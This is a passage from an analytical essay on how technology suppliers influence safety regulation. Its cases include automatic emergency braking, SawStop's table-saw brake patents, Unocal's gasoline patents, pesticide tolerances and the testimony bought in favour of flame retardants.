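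MEMA's *Vehicle Safety & Mobility* lists the comments MEMA submitted in August 2023 as being "in Support" of the proposed rule. By then its support carried less risk, because Congress had already decided there would be a mandate. MEMA sided with carmakers on one disputed detail, asking that drivers be able to switch AEB off, as a United Nations regulation allows if the driver takes two deliberate steps and the system turns itself back on at the next start. Safety groups opposed an off-switch, and NHTSA prohibited one.

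Individual suppliers disagreed about the requirement that cars avoid all contact in the track tests. Luminar, which made laser-based sensors, and Adasky, which makes heat-sensing cameras, said existing technology could meet it. ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis, which supply carmakers with a wide range of parts, considered it impracticable and favored the UN regulation. Suppliers that opposed the requirement generally wanted a rule that gave credit for slowing the car.

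This split may reflect the companies' products or their ties to carmakers. A strict test, especially at night, favors companies with specialized sensors because cheaper equipment might fail it. But ZF and Aptiv also had more existing business with carmakers to protect, and Hyundai Mobis belongs to the same group as a carmaker. They may also have been right about the engineering. Their public comments don't show which of these reasons explains their positions.

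Autotalks, which makes chips that let vehicles exchange warnings by radio, called NHTSA's rule "urgently needed," then petitioned the agency to add vehicle-to-vehicle communication to it. NHTSA (2024) refused the petition, which would have added a design standard to a rule that otherwise mostly sets performance requirements.

### The carmakers' resistance

Carmakers said they supported AEB but objected that the rule was too strict. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker. They asked the agency to allow low-speed contact, to let a car pass the test after several attempts and to permit an off-switch.

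The Alliance pointed out that only one of six vehicles in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided the vehicle ahead at every test speed and in every scenario, and that vehicle had not done so on every run. NHTSA replied that the successful vehicle cost less than the market average, so compliance need not be expensive. It also cited IIHS tests in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run at about 43 mph rose from 10 percent for the 2023 model year to 56 percent for 2024. NHTSA acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing, but said no existing vehicle had to meet every requirement yet. In November 2024 it made several technical changes to the rule but kept its main requirements.

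On January 17, 2025, the Alliance sued to stop the rule. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology," according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* describes the Alliance as representing suppliers as well as carmakers, so some parts makers belonged to a group that was suing over a rule the parts industry had supported.

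The court put the lawsuit on hold in February 2025 so the new administration could review the rule, and it was still on hold in late April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the main deadline to September 2031 in a press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency said that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light, and that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." It is also asking for evidence on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for safer vehicles, called the delay unnecessary (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 2029 deadline remains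 law until NHTSA completes the change.

The delay may reflect a real engineering problem. It also fits Kleit's model, because carmakers that expect a deadline to slip have less reason to order better sensors, and the resulting lack of progress supports an extension.

### How the two cases compare

| | Airbags | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Proof when the government proposed the rule | Laboratory tests only; no car on sale had one | On about 90 percent of new vehicles, but the required performance was mostly unproven |
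| Suppliers | Eaton and a few makers of components; GM built its own | Many, including large parts makers and specialists in sensors |
| Cost per car | $181 to $300 on GM cars in the mid-1970s; $815 on some 1986 Fords | About $23 on average beyond existing systems |
| Others who wanted the rule | Insurers and safety groups | Congress, insurers, safety groups and several cities |

The case for automatic emergency braking (AEB) itself was much stronger than the early case for airbags. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes and that the pedestrian version prevents about a quarter of pedestrian crashes. But these figures come from systems already on the road and don't show that every car can stop from 62 mph without hitting the vehicle ahead.

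The costs in the table aren't directly comparable. The airbag figures are prices that buyers paid for a complete system, and $181 in 1974 would be more than $1,000 today. The AEB figure is NHTSA's estimate of $354 million a year divided by about 15.5 million new vehicles, and carmakers said the agency undercounted their costs. Even if the true cost were several times higher, AEB would be far cheaper per car than the early airbags.

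That low cost also meant AEB suppliers had less to gain. NHTSA expects most vehicles to comply with better software. Only 5 percent would need another radar, at roughly $90 for each of those vehicles, or about $72 million a year in total. An airbag mandate in 1972 would have created an almost entirely new market, whereas the AEB mandate mostly requires improvements to equipment carmakers already buy. Many suppliers compete for the extra business, so each would get only part of it. A specialist whose sensor becomes necessary to pass the test could gain much more, which may be why some specialists supported the strict test.

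### What a supplier's support adds

In both cases, insurers, safety groups and public institutions were mainly responsible for winning a rule. DuPont was the dominant CFC producer, so it could weaken opposition to the phase-out by changing sides, but a supplier's support for a mandate doesn't remove its customers' opposition. The record therefore suggests that firms with safer technology seldom lead the campaign, at least when they have customers to offend, and gives little support to the idea that suppliers impose mandates on unwilling customers. The inventors of SawStop, a brake for table saws, had less to lose after the major toolmakers declined to license it.

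Suppliers can add knowledge about whether a standard is feasible. Carmakers may call a standard impossible when they would rather not comply. A supplier has the opposite incentive, so its disagreement is informative, particularly when it offers parts or test results that the regulator can check. Luminar's and Adasky's comments gave NHTSA a reason to doubt the carmakers, though both suppliers stood to benefit if the agency believed them.

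The 1969 airbag proposal shows the danger of relying on a developer's optimism, even when the developer will also have to pay for the technology. NHTSA was in a better position in 2024 because it had tested cars itself, but two years later it decided that automatic emergency braking (AEB) had advanced more slowly than it expected. A regulator should treat a supplier's claim that a standard is feasible as a reason to run tests, and those tests should cover the people the product might injure or fail to protect. Safety groups have complained that the AEB tests leave out cyclists and people in wheelchairs.

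## Who gains when a rule requires patented technology?

If a rule requires something a company has patented, competitors must pay that company a royalty, find another method or leave the market. The patent holder therefore doesn't depend on its customers' goodwill as the companies behind the airbag did. SawStop and Unocal both held such patents. SawStop asked openly for a rule and after 22 years had not obtained one. Unocal kept quiet about its pending patents and later had to defend its conduct against the federal government.

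### Why toolmakers turned SawStop down

Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent attorney and amateur woodworker, invented the SawStop brake in 1999. A saw with the brake puts a small electrical signal on its blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a human body conducts electricity and stores some charge, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal. The saw then drives a block of aluminum into the spinning teeth. The blade stops almost at once, and its momentum carries it below the table.

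Each time the safety system stops the saw, it uses up a $95 cartridge and usually ruins the blade. Replacing them takes about 15 minutes, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Users also have to switch the system off to cut metal or very wet wood, because these also conduct electricity.

Gass first tried to license the brake to existing toolmakers. Ryobi came closest to accepting. Hackaday (2017) reports that under a 2002 draft agreement, Ryobi would have paid 3 percent of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8 percent if the rest of the industry adopted it. Ryobi never completed the deal.

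Toolmakers thought the brake was too expensive and worried that customers would sue if it failed. They also had reason to fear lawsuits over saws without it. In 2001, Gass used a hot dog in place of a finger to demonstrate the brake to lawyers who defend manufacturers. A lawyer for Black & Decker spoke next and presented a hypothetical lawsuit involving SawStop. Gass took this to mean that once the industry adopted the brake, a court could treat any saw without one as defective.

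SawStop later sued most of the large toolmakers, alleging that they had agreed among themselves to refuse its licenses. A district judge dismissed the case within five months, as JLC's *SawStop Suit Stopped* reports, and SawStop appealed.

### Then SawStop turned the toolmakers down

SawStop began selling its own saws in late 2004 and became less interested in licensing its technology. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes letters that the toolmaker Grizzly gave to federal regulators. In 2011, Gass told Grizzly that SawStop would earn less from Grizzly's royalties than it could from selling the same number of saws itself. If the government required the technology, Gass added, SawStop would offer "non-discriminatory licenses to all manufacturers." Grizzly asked again in 2023, and SawStop's chief executive did not foresee an agreement "in our near future."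 Stanley Black & Decker says that SawStop also refused to license the technology to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009.

A simple formula shows why a mandate would change SawStop's answer. Let r be the royalty on each licensed saw, m the profit SawStop makes on a saw of its own, and d the share of licensed saws that replace a SawStop sale:

gain per licensed saw = r − d × m

Suppose SawStop earns a $40 royalty on each licensed saw and a $200 profit on each saw it sells itself. Licensing then pays only if fewer than one in five licensed saws replaces a SawStop sale. Without a mandate, licensed saws appeal mostly to buyers who want the brake and might otherwise buy from SawStop. With a mandate, SawStop would also collect royalties on cheap saws, whose buyers would probably never have paid the $900 or more that its own saws cost.

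### Twenty-two years at the safety commission

Gass and his colleagues petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) on April 15, 2003, before they had sold any saws. They asked for a performance standard, although Yandle would have expected a patent holder to want a design standard. Gass also contributed more than $40,000 to California legislators' campaigns in support of a state bill to require the technology, but the bill failed.

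The CPSC published a first notice in October 2011 and a proposed rule in May 2017. The rule would have limited the depth of the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a probe that stands in for a finger meets the spinning blade at 1 meter per second. UL, a safety-testing organization, had found that cuts that need complex treatment are usually deeper than 4 millimeters. The CPSC subtracted half a millimeter because the probe lacks the outermost layer of skin. At 1 meter per second, a finger moves 1 millimeter per millisecond, so the saw has about 3.5 milliseconds to react.

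The industry's alternative was a voluntary standard that called for improved blade guards from 2010, but many users remove the guards to see the cut better or because some cuts require it. The CPSC found no decline in injuries through 2021. In 2015 and again in 2016, UL proposed adding a limit like the CPSC's to the voluntary standard, but both votes failed.

In November 2023 the CPSC published a revised proposal with the same limit, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), in the Federal Register. The agency estimated that table-saw blades cause 49,176 medically treated injuries a year, costing society $3.97 billion. Amputations made up 9 percent of the injuries and 55 percent of the cost. The table compares the cost of injuries over a saw's lifetime with the cost of the rule, which includes the technology, replacement parts and the loss to people who would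 no longer buy a saw.

| Type of saw | Injury cost per saw | Cost of the rule per saw, low estimate | Cost of the rule per saw, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (small and portable) | $3,503 | $338 | $1,210 |
| Contractor (larger, for home workshops) | $5,750 | $531 | $1,376 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | $12,865 | $576 | $1,276 |

The CPSC put the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It counted the full cost of injuries as savings, although it assumed elsewhere in the analysis that the technology would prevent 90 percent of that cost. Using 90 percent, the net benefit from its figures is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

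Pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued using jury awards, account for 69 percent of the injury cost. If we count only medical bills and lost work, injuries from the average bench saw cost roughly $1,090, far above the low estimate of the rule's cost but slightly below the high one. The rule would also have hurt people who wanted a cheap saw, because the least expensive models would have more than doubled in price, to $400 or more. The agency expected total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent.

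These costs exclude royalties, which the CPSC couldn't estimate because SawStop had offered no terms. If SawStop's competitors sold 400,000 saws a year at an average wholesale price of $400, the 8 percent royalty from the Ryobi draft would bring SawStop $12.8 million a year. That is about 1 percent of the lower estimate of net benefit, too little to have made the rule a bad one. SawStop could have done more damage by demanding a much higher royalty or refusing to license at all.

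### Why a performance standard didn't solve the patent problem

The proposed rule let toolmakers use any method that passed the test, and at least two companies besides SawStop had one. Bosch's REAXX saw used an explosive charge to drop the blade below the table without destroying the blade. The Austrian company Felder sells a saw that senses a hand before it touches the blade and pulls the blade down with electromagnets. In the CPSC's tests, the SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters into the probe and the Bosch saw cut 1.8 to 2.5, both within the limit.

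But Bosch could not sell its saw in the United States. SawStop had complained to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017, four months before the CPSC proposed its rule, the trade commission found that the REAXX infringed two SawStop patents and barred its import. Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017) therefore called the proposal a likely "huge boon" to SawStop, even though it named no technology. Bosch and SawStop settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back. Felder offered its system only on machines that cost more than $25,000, which was little help to a company that makes $300 bench saws.

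A performance standard lets firms choose their own method only if they can find one that a competitor hasn't patented. SawStop's patents covered the brake itself and ways of detecting motion and retracting a blade. By 2016 Gass had filed more than 140 patent applications and obtained more than 100 patents. Stanley Black & Decker quoted him as saying that "we've tried to patent everything that we could" to prevent toolmakers from using the technology without a license. With patents that broad, a performance standard could work much like a design standard.

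The CPSC replied that a rule would encourage new inventions. It proposed to give the industry 36 months to comply, although the law normally allows at most six months. It also pointed out that it had no power to license patents or control prices.

The commissioners voted 3–1 to publish the proposal but disagreed sharply about the patents. Peter Feldman, who dissented, argued in a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) that the agency risked creating a monopoly without knowing which patents mattered or on what terms rivals could use them. On the same day, Feldman (2023) wrote to SawStop and its German parent, TTS, to ask whether they would commit to free use of the patents or fair licenses. He noted that in 2019 a TTS executive had declined to "craft a workable license structure" until doing so no longer looked futile.

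Commissioner Richard Trumka thought the patent problem might not exist. Several large toolmakers had jointly developed their own safety technology, and he suspected they already had the rights they needed but feared lawsuits over their other saws. Trumka wanted a much earlier deadline, perhaps 30 days, and said waiting three years meant 150,000 more severe injuries. That figure is too high, because the rule covered only new saws. About 10 million saws were in use in 2021 and toolmakers sold roughly 650,000 a year, so older saws would have caused most injuries for years whatever the deadline.

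### One patent out of more than a hundred

On February 28, 2024, SawStop promised to give up U.S. Patent 9,724,840 on the day the proposed safety rule took effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024) reports that chief executive Matt Howard said opponents had called this patent their "key obstacle" to offering safer saws. In the longer statement that Industry Today printed, he said the offer balanced the company's mission with its business responsibilities. When he was asked at a CPSC hearing about licensing the other patents, Howard said that none of them would stop competitors, as far as he knew, and that SawStop was "not a gatekeeper."

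Despite the promise, the toolmakers' trade association, the Power Tool Institute, told the same hearing that the rule could still create a monopoly, according to *Proponents say a new standard is long overdue*. The promise also didn't protect competitors before the rule's effective date. They needed compliant saws ready by then, but SawStop could sue them in the meantime for making or using the patented technology, even to develop those saws.

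On May 14, 2024, SawStop sued Felder, alleging that Felder's system infringed three patents (SawStop, 2024). None was the patent SawStop had promised to free. One covered motion detection and another covered blade retraction. In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, Feldman and Dziak (2024) called SawStop "very much a gatekeeper" and accused it of exploiting the CPSC's rulemaking to build a monopoly.

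The lawsuit contradicts Howard's testimony that other patents would not get in the way, but it is weak evidence of how SawStop would have behaved under a mandate. The companies settled on confidential terms within 11 weeks, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*, so Felder may have obtained a license. SawStop had also said for years that it would license everyone only after a rule passed. Its refusal to make that promise binding is stronger evidence against it. A company that expected to license its remaining patents on fair terms would have lost little by signing, and would have answered its critics' best argument.

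In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would drop the rule. Feldman, by then acting chairman, said the agency would not give foreign competitors an unfair advantage over American manufacturers. The next month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law, also urged the government to abandon the proposal as harmful to competition. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the National Consumers League objected, citing 4,000 amputations a year. The withdrawal took effect on September 29, 2025, and the CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to revive the rule (Federal Register, 2025).

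SawStop didn't get the mandate it wanted, but it can still sell its saws at premium prices. The toolmakers that opposed the rule can keep selling cheap saws without the brake. They also had money at stake when they warned of a monopoly, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

### What Unocal told California

The California Air Resources Board began work on cleaner gasoline in the late 1980s. Unocal gave the board its research on how the composition of gasoline affects a car's emissions. In its complaint, the FTC (2003) accused Unocal of the "subversion" of the state's rulemaking. It alleged that Unocal had told the board and two industry groups that the research was in the public domain while seeking a patent that would let it charge for the results. At the time, American patent applications stayed secret until the government granted the patent, so the board could not have looked this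 one up.

Refiners spent millions of dollars adapting to the new rules before Unocal revealed its patents, according to Sheppard Mullin. The rules applied to summer gasoline, which California required for up to eight months of the year. The FTC calculated that the patents could cost Californians more than $500 million a year, equivalent to the court-approved royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon on about 8.7 billion gallons. Unocal's own expert expected refiners to pass on about 90 percent of the royalty, so drivers would have paid about $450 million of it and refiners the rest.

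Unocal denied wrongdoing. After the trial, Unocal (2005) argued that the board would have adopted the same kind of rule without its research. One disputed limit was on T50, the temperature at which half of a gasoline sample has boiled off, and Unocal said the board would have regulated T50 anyway. It also argued that no workable alternative would have infringed its patents less often. The FTC alleged that an informed board would not have adopted rules that overlapped so heavily with the patents.

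Even if Unocal was right about the rule, its silence could have increased the royalty. Before refiners rebuild their plants, they will pay no more for a patented method than it saves them over the next-best one. Afterward they would also have to pay to rebuild again:

highest royalty before investment = cost of next-best method − cost of patented method

highest royalty after investment = the same difference + cost of switching

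Suppose the patented method is 2 cents a gallon cheaper than the alternative, and switching later would cost another 5 cents a gallon. The patent holder could charge up to 2 cents before refiners invest in the method and up to 7 cents afterward. Economists call this extra bargaining power hold-up. If no other method satisfies the rule, the only limit on the royalty is what refiners can pay and still stay in business.

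### Does the right to lobby include a right to deceive?

Unocal's main legal defense was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, under which antitrust law generally does not punish attempts to influence the government. In *Noerr* (1961), truckers sued railroads over a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. In *Pennington* (1965), a small coal company complained that large ones and the miners' union had lobbied for a minimum wage that small companies would struggle to pay. This was an attempt to raise rivals' costs, but the Court held that such lobbying did not violate antitrust law even if its purpose was to eliminate competitors.

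The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects people's right to petition the government, and it lets officials hear from firms that know an industry well because they have a stake in it. A firm that openly asks for a mandate therefore faces little antitrust risk. SawStop's petition was legal, even though critics could accuse the company of seeking a monopoly.

Unocal claimed that its conduct was immune "regardless of its purpose or effect." In November 2003, FTC administrative law judge Michael Chappell largely agreed and dismissed the complaint. He considered the board's rulemaking similar to legislation, where courts protect lobbying most strongly, and concluded that the patent questions lay outside the FTC's authority. Oil & Gas Journal's *FTC judge rules for Unocal in latest California RFG patent battle* notes that he did not decide whether Unocal had misled anyone.

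The FTC's five commissioners unanimously reversed that decision in July 2004. Their chairman, Timothy Muris, wrote that Unocal's argument would allow a company to "lie to a government rulemaker" about its patents and "then swing the trap shut" once the rule was in force. The commissioners did not remove protection from every false statement. According to the FTC, a firm loses it only in limited circumstances, such as when:

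- the false statement comes outside the political arena;
- the firm makes it deliberately, and others can check the facts;
- the statement is central to the outcome;
- a court can show and correct its effect without undermining the agency that the firm deceived.

The commissioners thought the gasoline rulemaking could fall outside the political arena because the board allegedly had limited discretion, expected companies to be truthful and depended on them for technical information.

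Supporters of broad immunity argue that officials hear exaggerated claims all the time and can investigate them. If a competitor could bring an antitrust suit over every disputed forecast, honest firms might stop offering information, and judges would have to decide why officials voted as they did. These concerns are serious for predictions and opinions but less so for patents, because a company knows whether it has applied for one, and a false answer gives the regulator nothing useful. The FTC's condition about the outcome is the hardest to satisfy, and Unocal contested that point in detail.

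The trial ended in January 2005, but the judge never ruled on the evidence. Chevron had agreed to buy Unocal for about $18 billion, and the FTC objected that Chevron could use the patents to coordinate prices with other refiners. In June 2005 the companies settled both matters, without admitting a violation, by agreeing to stop enforcing the patents, drop their infringement suits and release the patents to the public. Consumers who had paid higher prices brought a separate class action, which Unocal settled for $48 million, according to Tycko & Zavareei. Because of the FTC settlement, no appeals court reviewed the commissioners' view of deception.

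### What each safeguard would cost inventors

A patent rewards an inventor with whatever customers will pay for the invention. A mandate adds to that reward by forcing other people to buy the invention. In principle, a government could remove only the added part and leave the inventor as well off as before the mandate.

Strict limits on royalties would do less harm to invention in the table-saw market than in the gasoline market. Woodworkers will pay to protect their own fingers, and SawStop built a successful business without a mandate. Few drivers will pay extra for cleaner gasoline, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A refiner therefore has much less reason to research cleaner fuel unless it expects a rule to require it, and strict limits on its royalties could discourage that research.

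A regulator can require anyone who submits technical evidence to reveal related patents and pending applications. This puts little burden on an honest inventor beyond legal work and giving competitors some warning. It would have prevented Unocal from surprising refiners, who could have bargained before rebuilding or asked the board for different limits. To make the requirement effective, the government could bar a firm that hid a patent from enforcing it against companies that were obeying the rule.

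Disclosure would have helped less in the SawStop case. The company's issued patents were already public, but toolmakers couldn't tell from a list of more than 100 which ones a new design would infringe. Disclosure also doesn't make a patent cheaper to license.

**Binding license terms.** Stanley Black & Decker asked the CPSC to require SawStop to commit to fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory licenses before the agency finished the rule. SawStop would also have had to give up its right to shut out any company willing to pay a fair rate. Gass's 2011 promise covered only discrimination, so a royalty of $200 a saw would satisfy it if every competitor paid the same. SawStop would pay no royalty, which would give it a large cost advantage.

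The basis for the royalty matters as much as the percentage. On a saw with a wholesale price of $300, 8 percent comes to $24. The CPSC estimated that the additional components cost $58 to $74, and 8 percent of $74 is about $6. Stanley Black & Decker, which expected to pay the royalty, wanted the smaller basis. But a brake may be worth far more to a buyer than its parts cost, so a court that considered only the cost of the parts could award the inventor too little.

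Inventors who sell their own products lose the most from such terms, because they give up the right to be the only seller. They may also have to sue to collect from companies that delay payment. But they still earn something on every unit the mandate covers, so this safeguard preserves much more of the reward than free access does. The CPSC could not have forced SawStop to sign, but it could have declined to issue a final rule until the company did.

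Dedicating a patent to the public ends royalties and lets every firm compete, but it also takes away the inventor's remaining income from the patent. That was a suitable remedy for Unocal, if the FTC's allegations were true, because the company would otherwise have profited from deceiving a regulator. If every mandate required it, inventors would have a reason to oppose rules that use their technology, or to hide what it can do. The public could avoid this by buying the patents. If the table-saw rule was worth more than $1 billion a year, paying even $100 million for the patents would have been a bargain.

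If regulators wait for the patents to expire, inventors keep their ordinary reward, but the public loses the benefit of the rule in the meantime. By the CPSC's figures, adjusted for 90 percent effectiveness, each year's sales of saws without the technology would cost society a net $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. A bill in Congress would have blocked the rule until at least five years after the relevant patents had expired or become free. The wait could also be hard to define, because inventors keep patenting improvements. In 2021, the government issued one of the patents in the Felder suit, 22 years after Gass invented the brake.

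A regulator can delay a mandate until at least two independent suppliers pass its test, or set the test at a level both can pass. The first inventor keeps its patent, but competition limits the royalty it can charge. The prospect of a mandate also gives a second inventor an incentive. The second technology has to be legally independent of the first, which Bosch's was not, and affordable, which Felder's was not for most buyers.

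If a regulator won't act without a second supplier, toolmakers that dislike a rule can block it by not developing an alternative. But this condition would also have given SawStop a reason to tolerate competition, because each infringement suit could have reduced its chance of getting a mandate from the CPSC.

Disclosure would probably have prevented most of the harm in California if the board had acted on it before refiners invested. For table saws, a license agreement with a maximum royalty, signed before the final vote, would have been better. SawStop would have lost some of its power over competitors but would still have been paid for every brake the rule required.

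## Is the mandated product safer when its seller supplied the evidence?

A license agreement can limit what a sponsor charges for its technology, but the rule still isn't worth its cost if the technology makes nobody safer. A firm usually knows more about the hazards of its products than the officials who regulate them, because it runs the tests and hears the complaints, so it can influence a rule by choosing which evidence to show them. Unocal hid a fact about its patents, but firms can also be selective in what they disclose about the hazard itself.

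An honest regulator who sees mostly bad news about one product and good news about another will favor the second, so this kind of regulatory capture doesn't require a corrupt official. The political scientist Rebecca Perlman, quoted in Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), thinks scholars have paid too much attention to "complicit regulators" and too little to how producers "leverage information itself."

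### Why a firm would condemn its own product

The ratchet effect gives a firm a reason to hide good news about what it can achieve. A patent that is about to expire gives it a reason to reveal bad news about what it already sells. Once generic makers can copy the old product, a ban on that product may push their customers toward the firm's newer, patented one. In simplified form:

gain from a ban = s × (own sales + generic sales) × profit on new product − own sales × profit on old product

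Here s is the share of the old product's buyers who would switch to the new one. Suppose buyers purchase 100 units of the old product, s is 80 percent, and the firm earns $10 on each unit of the new product.

| | Before the patent expires | After the patent expires |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own sales of the old product | 100 | 30 |
| Generic makers' sales | 0 | 70 |
| Firm's profit per unit of the old product | $10 | $2 |
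| Firm's gain from a ban | −$200 | +$740 |

The old product is equally dangerous in both columns. The firm's interest in a ban depends on the patent, so a regulator can learn little about the hazard from the timing of the firm's request. The hazard may still be real, and the firm may be the only one that knows about it.

### Stricter limits on older pesticides

*For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman 2019) summarizes a study of whether pesticide companies behave this way. The study, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, examined changes between 1996 and 2015 in American "tolerances," the maximum amounts of pesticide residue allowed on food. There are thousands of these limits, and companies' requests to change them are public, so Perlman could compare what firms asked for with what regulators did.

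Older pesticides have usually lost their patents and face generic competition, so a pesticide's age and patent status indicate the company's financial interest in it. After accounting for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, Perlman found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in tolerances. Companies also asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

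Perlman extended the work in a 2023 book, *Regulating Risk*. According to Winslett's (2024) review, older pesticides were considerably more likely to face a stricter limit or lose access to the market, even after Perlman controlled for other factors. The book also compares companies with farm groups, which were no more likely to seek stricter limits on out-of-patent pesticides than on patented ones. Farmers benefit from cheap pesticides, so they are not neutral, but the comparison makes it less likely that everyone was simply reacting to the same evidence of danger.

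A pesticide's age is still an imperfect measure of a firm's motive. Companies tested older pesticides by older methods, and regulators have had longer to discover what is wrong with them. Controlling for known safety characteristics only partly solves this problem, because much of what regulators know came from the companies. Winslett also criticizes the book for not testing rival explanations directly enough, which leaves it unclear how much of any given restriction Perlman's theory explains.

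Another study of EPA decisions under the 1996 pesticide law, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, gives mixed support. It found that an additional half million dollars of spending on a pesticide predicted a 2 percent increase in its probability of keeping its registration. Firms may work harder to defend products that sell well, or the EPA may give weight to products that farmers rely on. Spending was much less closely related to changes in tolerances, where Perlman found an effect of financial interest. But high spending on a pesticide doesn't always mean high profit, because a generic can sell in large quantities while earning each maker very little. The study also found that the EPA more often canceled pesticides that were dangerous to the people handling them.

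If the law requires proof that an existing product is safe, a company can also get rid of an old product by not supplying the proof. This is less risky for its reputation than announcing that it has been selling something harmful. Perlman found in congressional testimony that companies with new products had supported laws requiring regulators to re-examine old pesticides. Environmental and consumer groups often had their own reasons to want stricter rules, so the companies had allies, much as Yandle's theory predicts.

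Drug companies seem to use such tactics less often. Since 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received about 200 requests to decide whether a company stopped selling a drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Perlman found nine in which a drug company behaved as the theory predicts, and in three of those the company got the decision it wanted. Winslett suggests that the difference arises partly because harm is harder to trace to a pesticide than to a drug. The low number also fits the view that firms that would gain from a rule usually keep quiet.

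### Syngenta's lawsuit over metolachlor

Perlman's leading example is a lawsuit that the chemical company Syngenta brought against the EPA in 2002. Its immediate aim, according to Syngenta (2002), was to stop the EPA from registering generic versions of metolachlor, a weedkiller that the company had stopped selling. Perlman describes the suit more broadly, as one over the agency's failure to ban a pesticide Syngenta had invented.

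Federal judge Tilley (2011) described the history of the herbicide metolachlor in *Syngenta Crop v. US Enviro. Protect*. The EPA first registered it in 1976, and twenty years later it was the second most widely used herbicide in the United States. Metolachlor is an equal mixture of two mirror-image forms of a molecule, one of which kills weeds better. In 1996, one of Syngenta's predecessor companies applied to register s-metolachlor, which consists mainly of the more effective form and controls weeds at about 62.5 percent of the metolachlor dose. Because the company was not ready to give up such a popular product at once, it proposed to phase in s-metolachlor over three to five years.

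Syngenta asked the EPA to cancel its metolachlor registrations in 1999. Three generic makers then applied to sell copies. They could use a simpler procedure only while a similar product was registered, so the EPA kept one of Syngenta's registrations against the company's wishes. It approved the copies in March and April 2002, before cancelling that registration. In 2011 Judge Tilley ruled for the EPA, noting that the law set no deadline for the agency to act on a company's request to cancel. One of the generic makers had accused Syngenta of bad faith and produced two internal Syngenta memos. Tilley thought they showed only the "appropriate business decisions" of a company in a competitive market.

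The new product may still have made the public safer. Syngenta said that farmers got the same effect from 35 percent less active ingredient, or about 20 million fewer pounds a year. A document from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, describes the two versions as similar in how the body absorbs them and in their short-term toxicity, but it had cancer and fertility studies only for the old mixture. If a pound of each does about the same harm, the smaller dose is an improvement.

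But the EPA had concluded in 1995 that most uses of the old metolachlor posed no unreasonable risk, and nobody then established how much safer its replacement was. When the first generic maker applied in 2000, the EPA found that neither it nor Syngenta had supplied enough information to compare the risks, and asked both for more. EPA scientists had earlier noted that they lacked fully acceptable long-term studies of either version in fish and aquatic invertebrates. Syngenta had also relied partly on studies of the old version to register the new one.

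Most of the environmental benefit came before the lawsuit and without a ban. Syngenta estimated that farmers had already used about 60 million fewer pounds of herbicide by the end of the 2001 season. Keeping the generics out would have stopped some farmers from going back to the old product, but it would also have denied them a cheaper weedkiller. The record supports the claim that s-metolachlor reduced the amount of herbicide on fields. It doesn't show how much harm that prevented, so we can't judge from it whether a ban would have been worth the higher price.

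### False testimony for flame retardants

California's furniture standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), had helped create demand for flame retardants in American furniture, and the makers of those chemicals wanted to preserve it. Doctors, environmentalists and some firefighters worried about the chemicals' long-term health effects, and California legislators proposed several bills to reduce their use.

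In 2011 David Heimbach, a burn surgeon, testified against one of these bills. According to Callahan and Roe's (2012) *Chicago Tribune* investigation, he told senators about a seven-week-old girl who lay on a pillow without flame retardants when a candle started a fire. He said half her body was burned and she died after about three weeks in the hospital. The investigation found that he had made up such stories. A group called Citizens for Fire Safety paid him $240,000 in 2010 and 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says*.

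Despite its name, the group was created by the three largest makers of flame retardants, as Wilce reported for PR Watch. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015) cites an industry consultant who said the group spent $22 million opposing a single California measure in 2007. According to state records, it also paid Sacramento lobbyists more than $4 million from 2007 through 2012. Senator Mark Leno said the group had opposed all five bills on flame retardants in eight years. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, long denied any role in the campaign, but a consultant who had worked on it contradicted this.

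In Yandle's theory, bootleggers benefit from the moral case that sincere Baptists make, but the flame-retardant makers hired someone to make that case for them. Using a front group also makes a chemical company less likely to anger customers who would prefer a cheaper or less controversial way to make furniture. Airbag suppliers faced the same risk of angering their customers.

The false testimony should reduce our confidence in the rest of what the group said, but it does not prove that flame retardants fail to prevent deaths, since a firm can lie in support of a useful product. Other evidence was also unfavorable. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, the *Tribune* reporters concluded that the chemicals were toxic and "don't even work as promised." The Center for Public Integrity more cautiously calls them "potentially ineffective."

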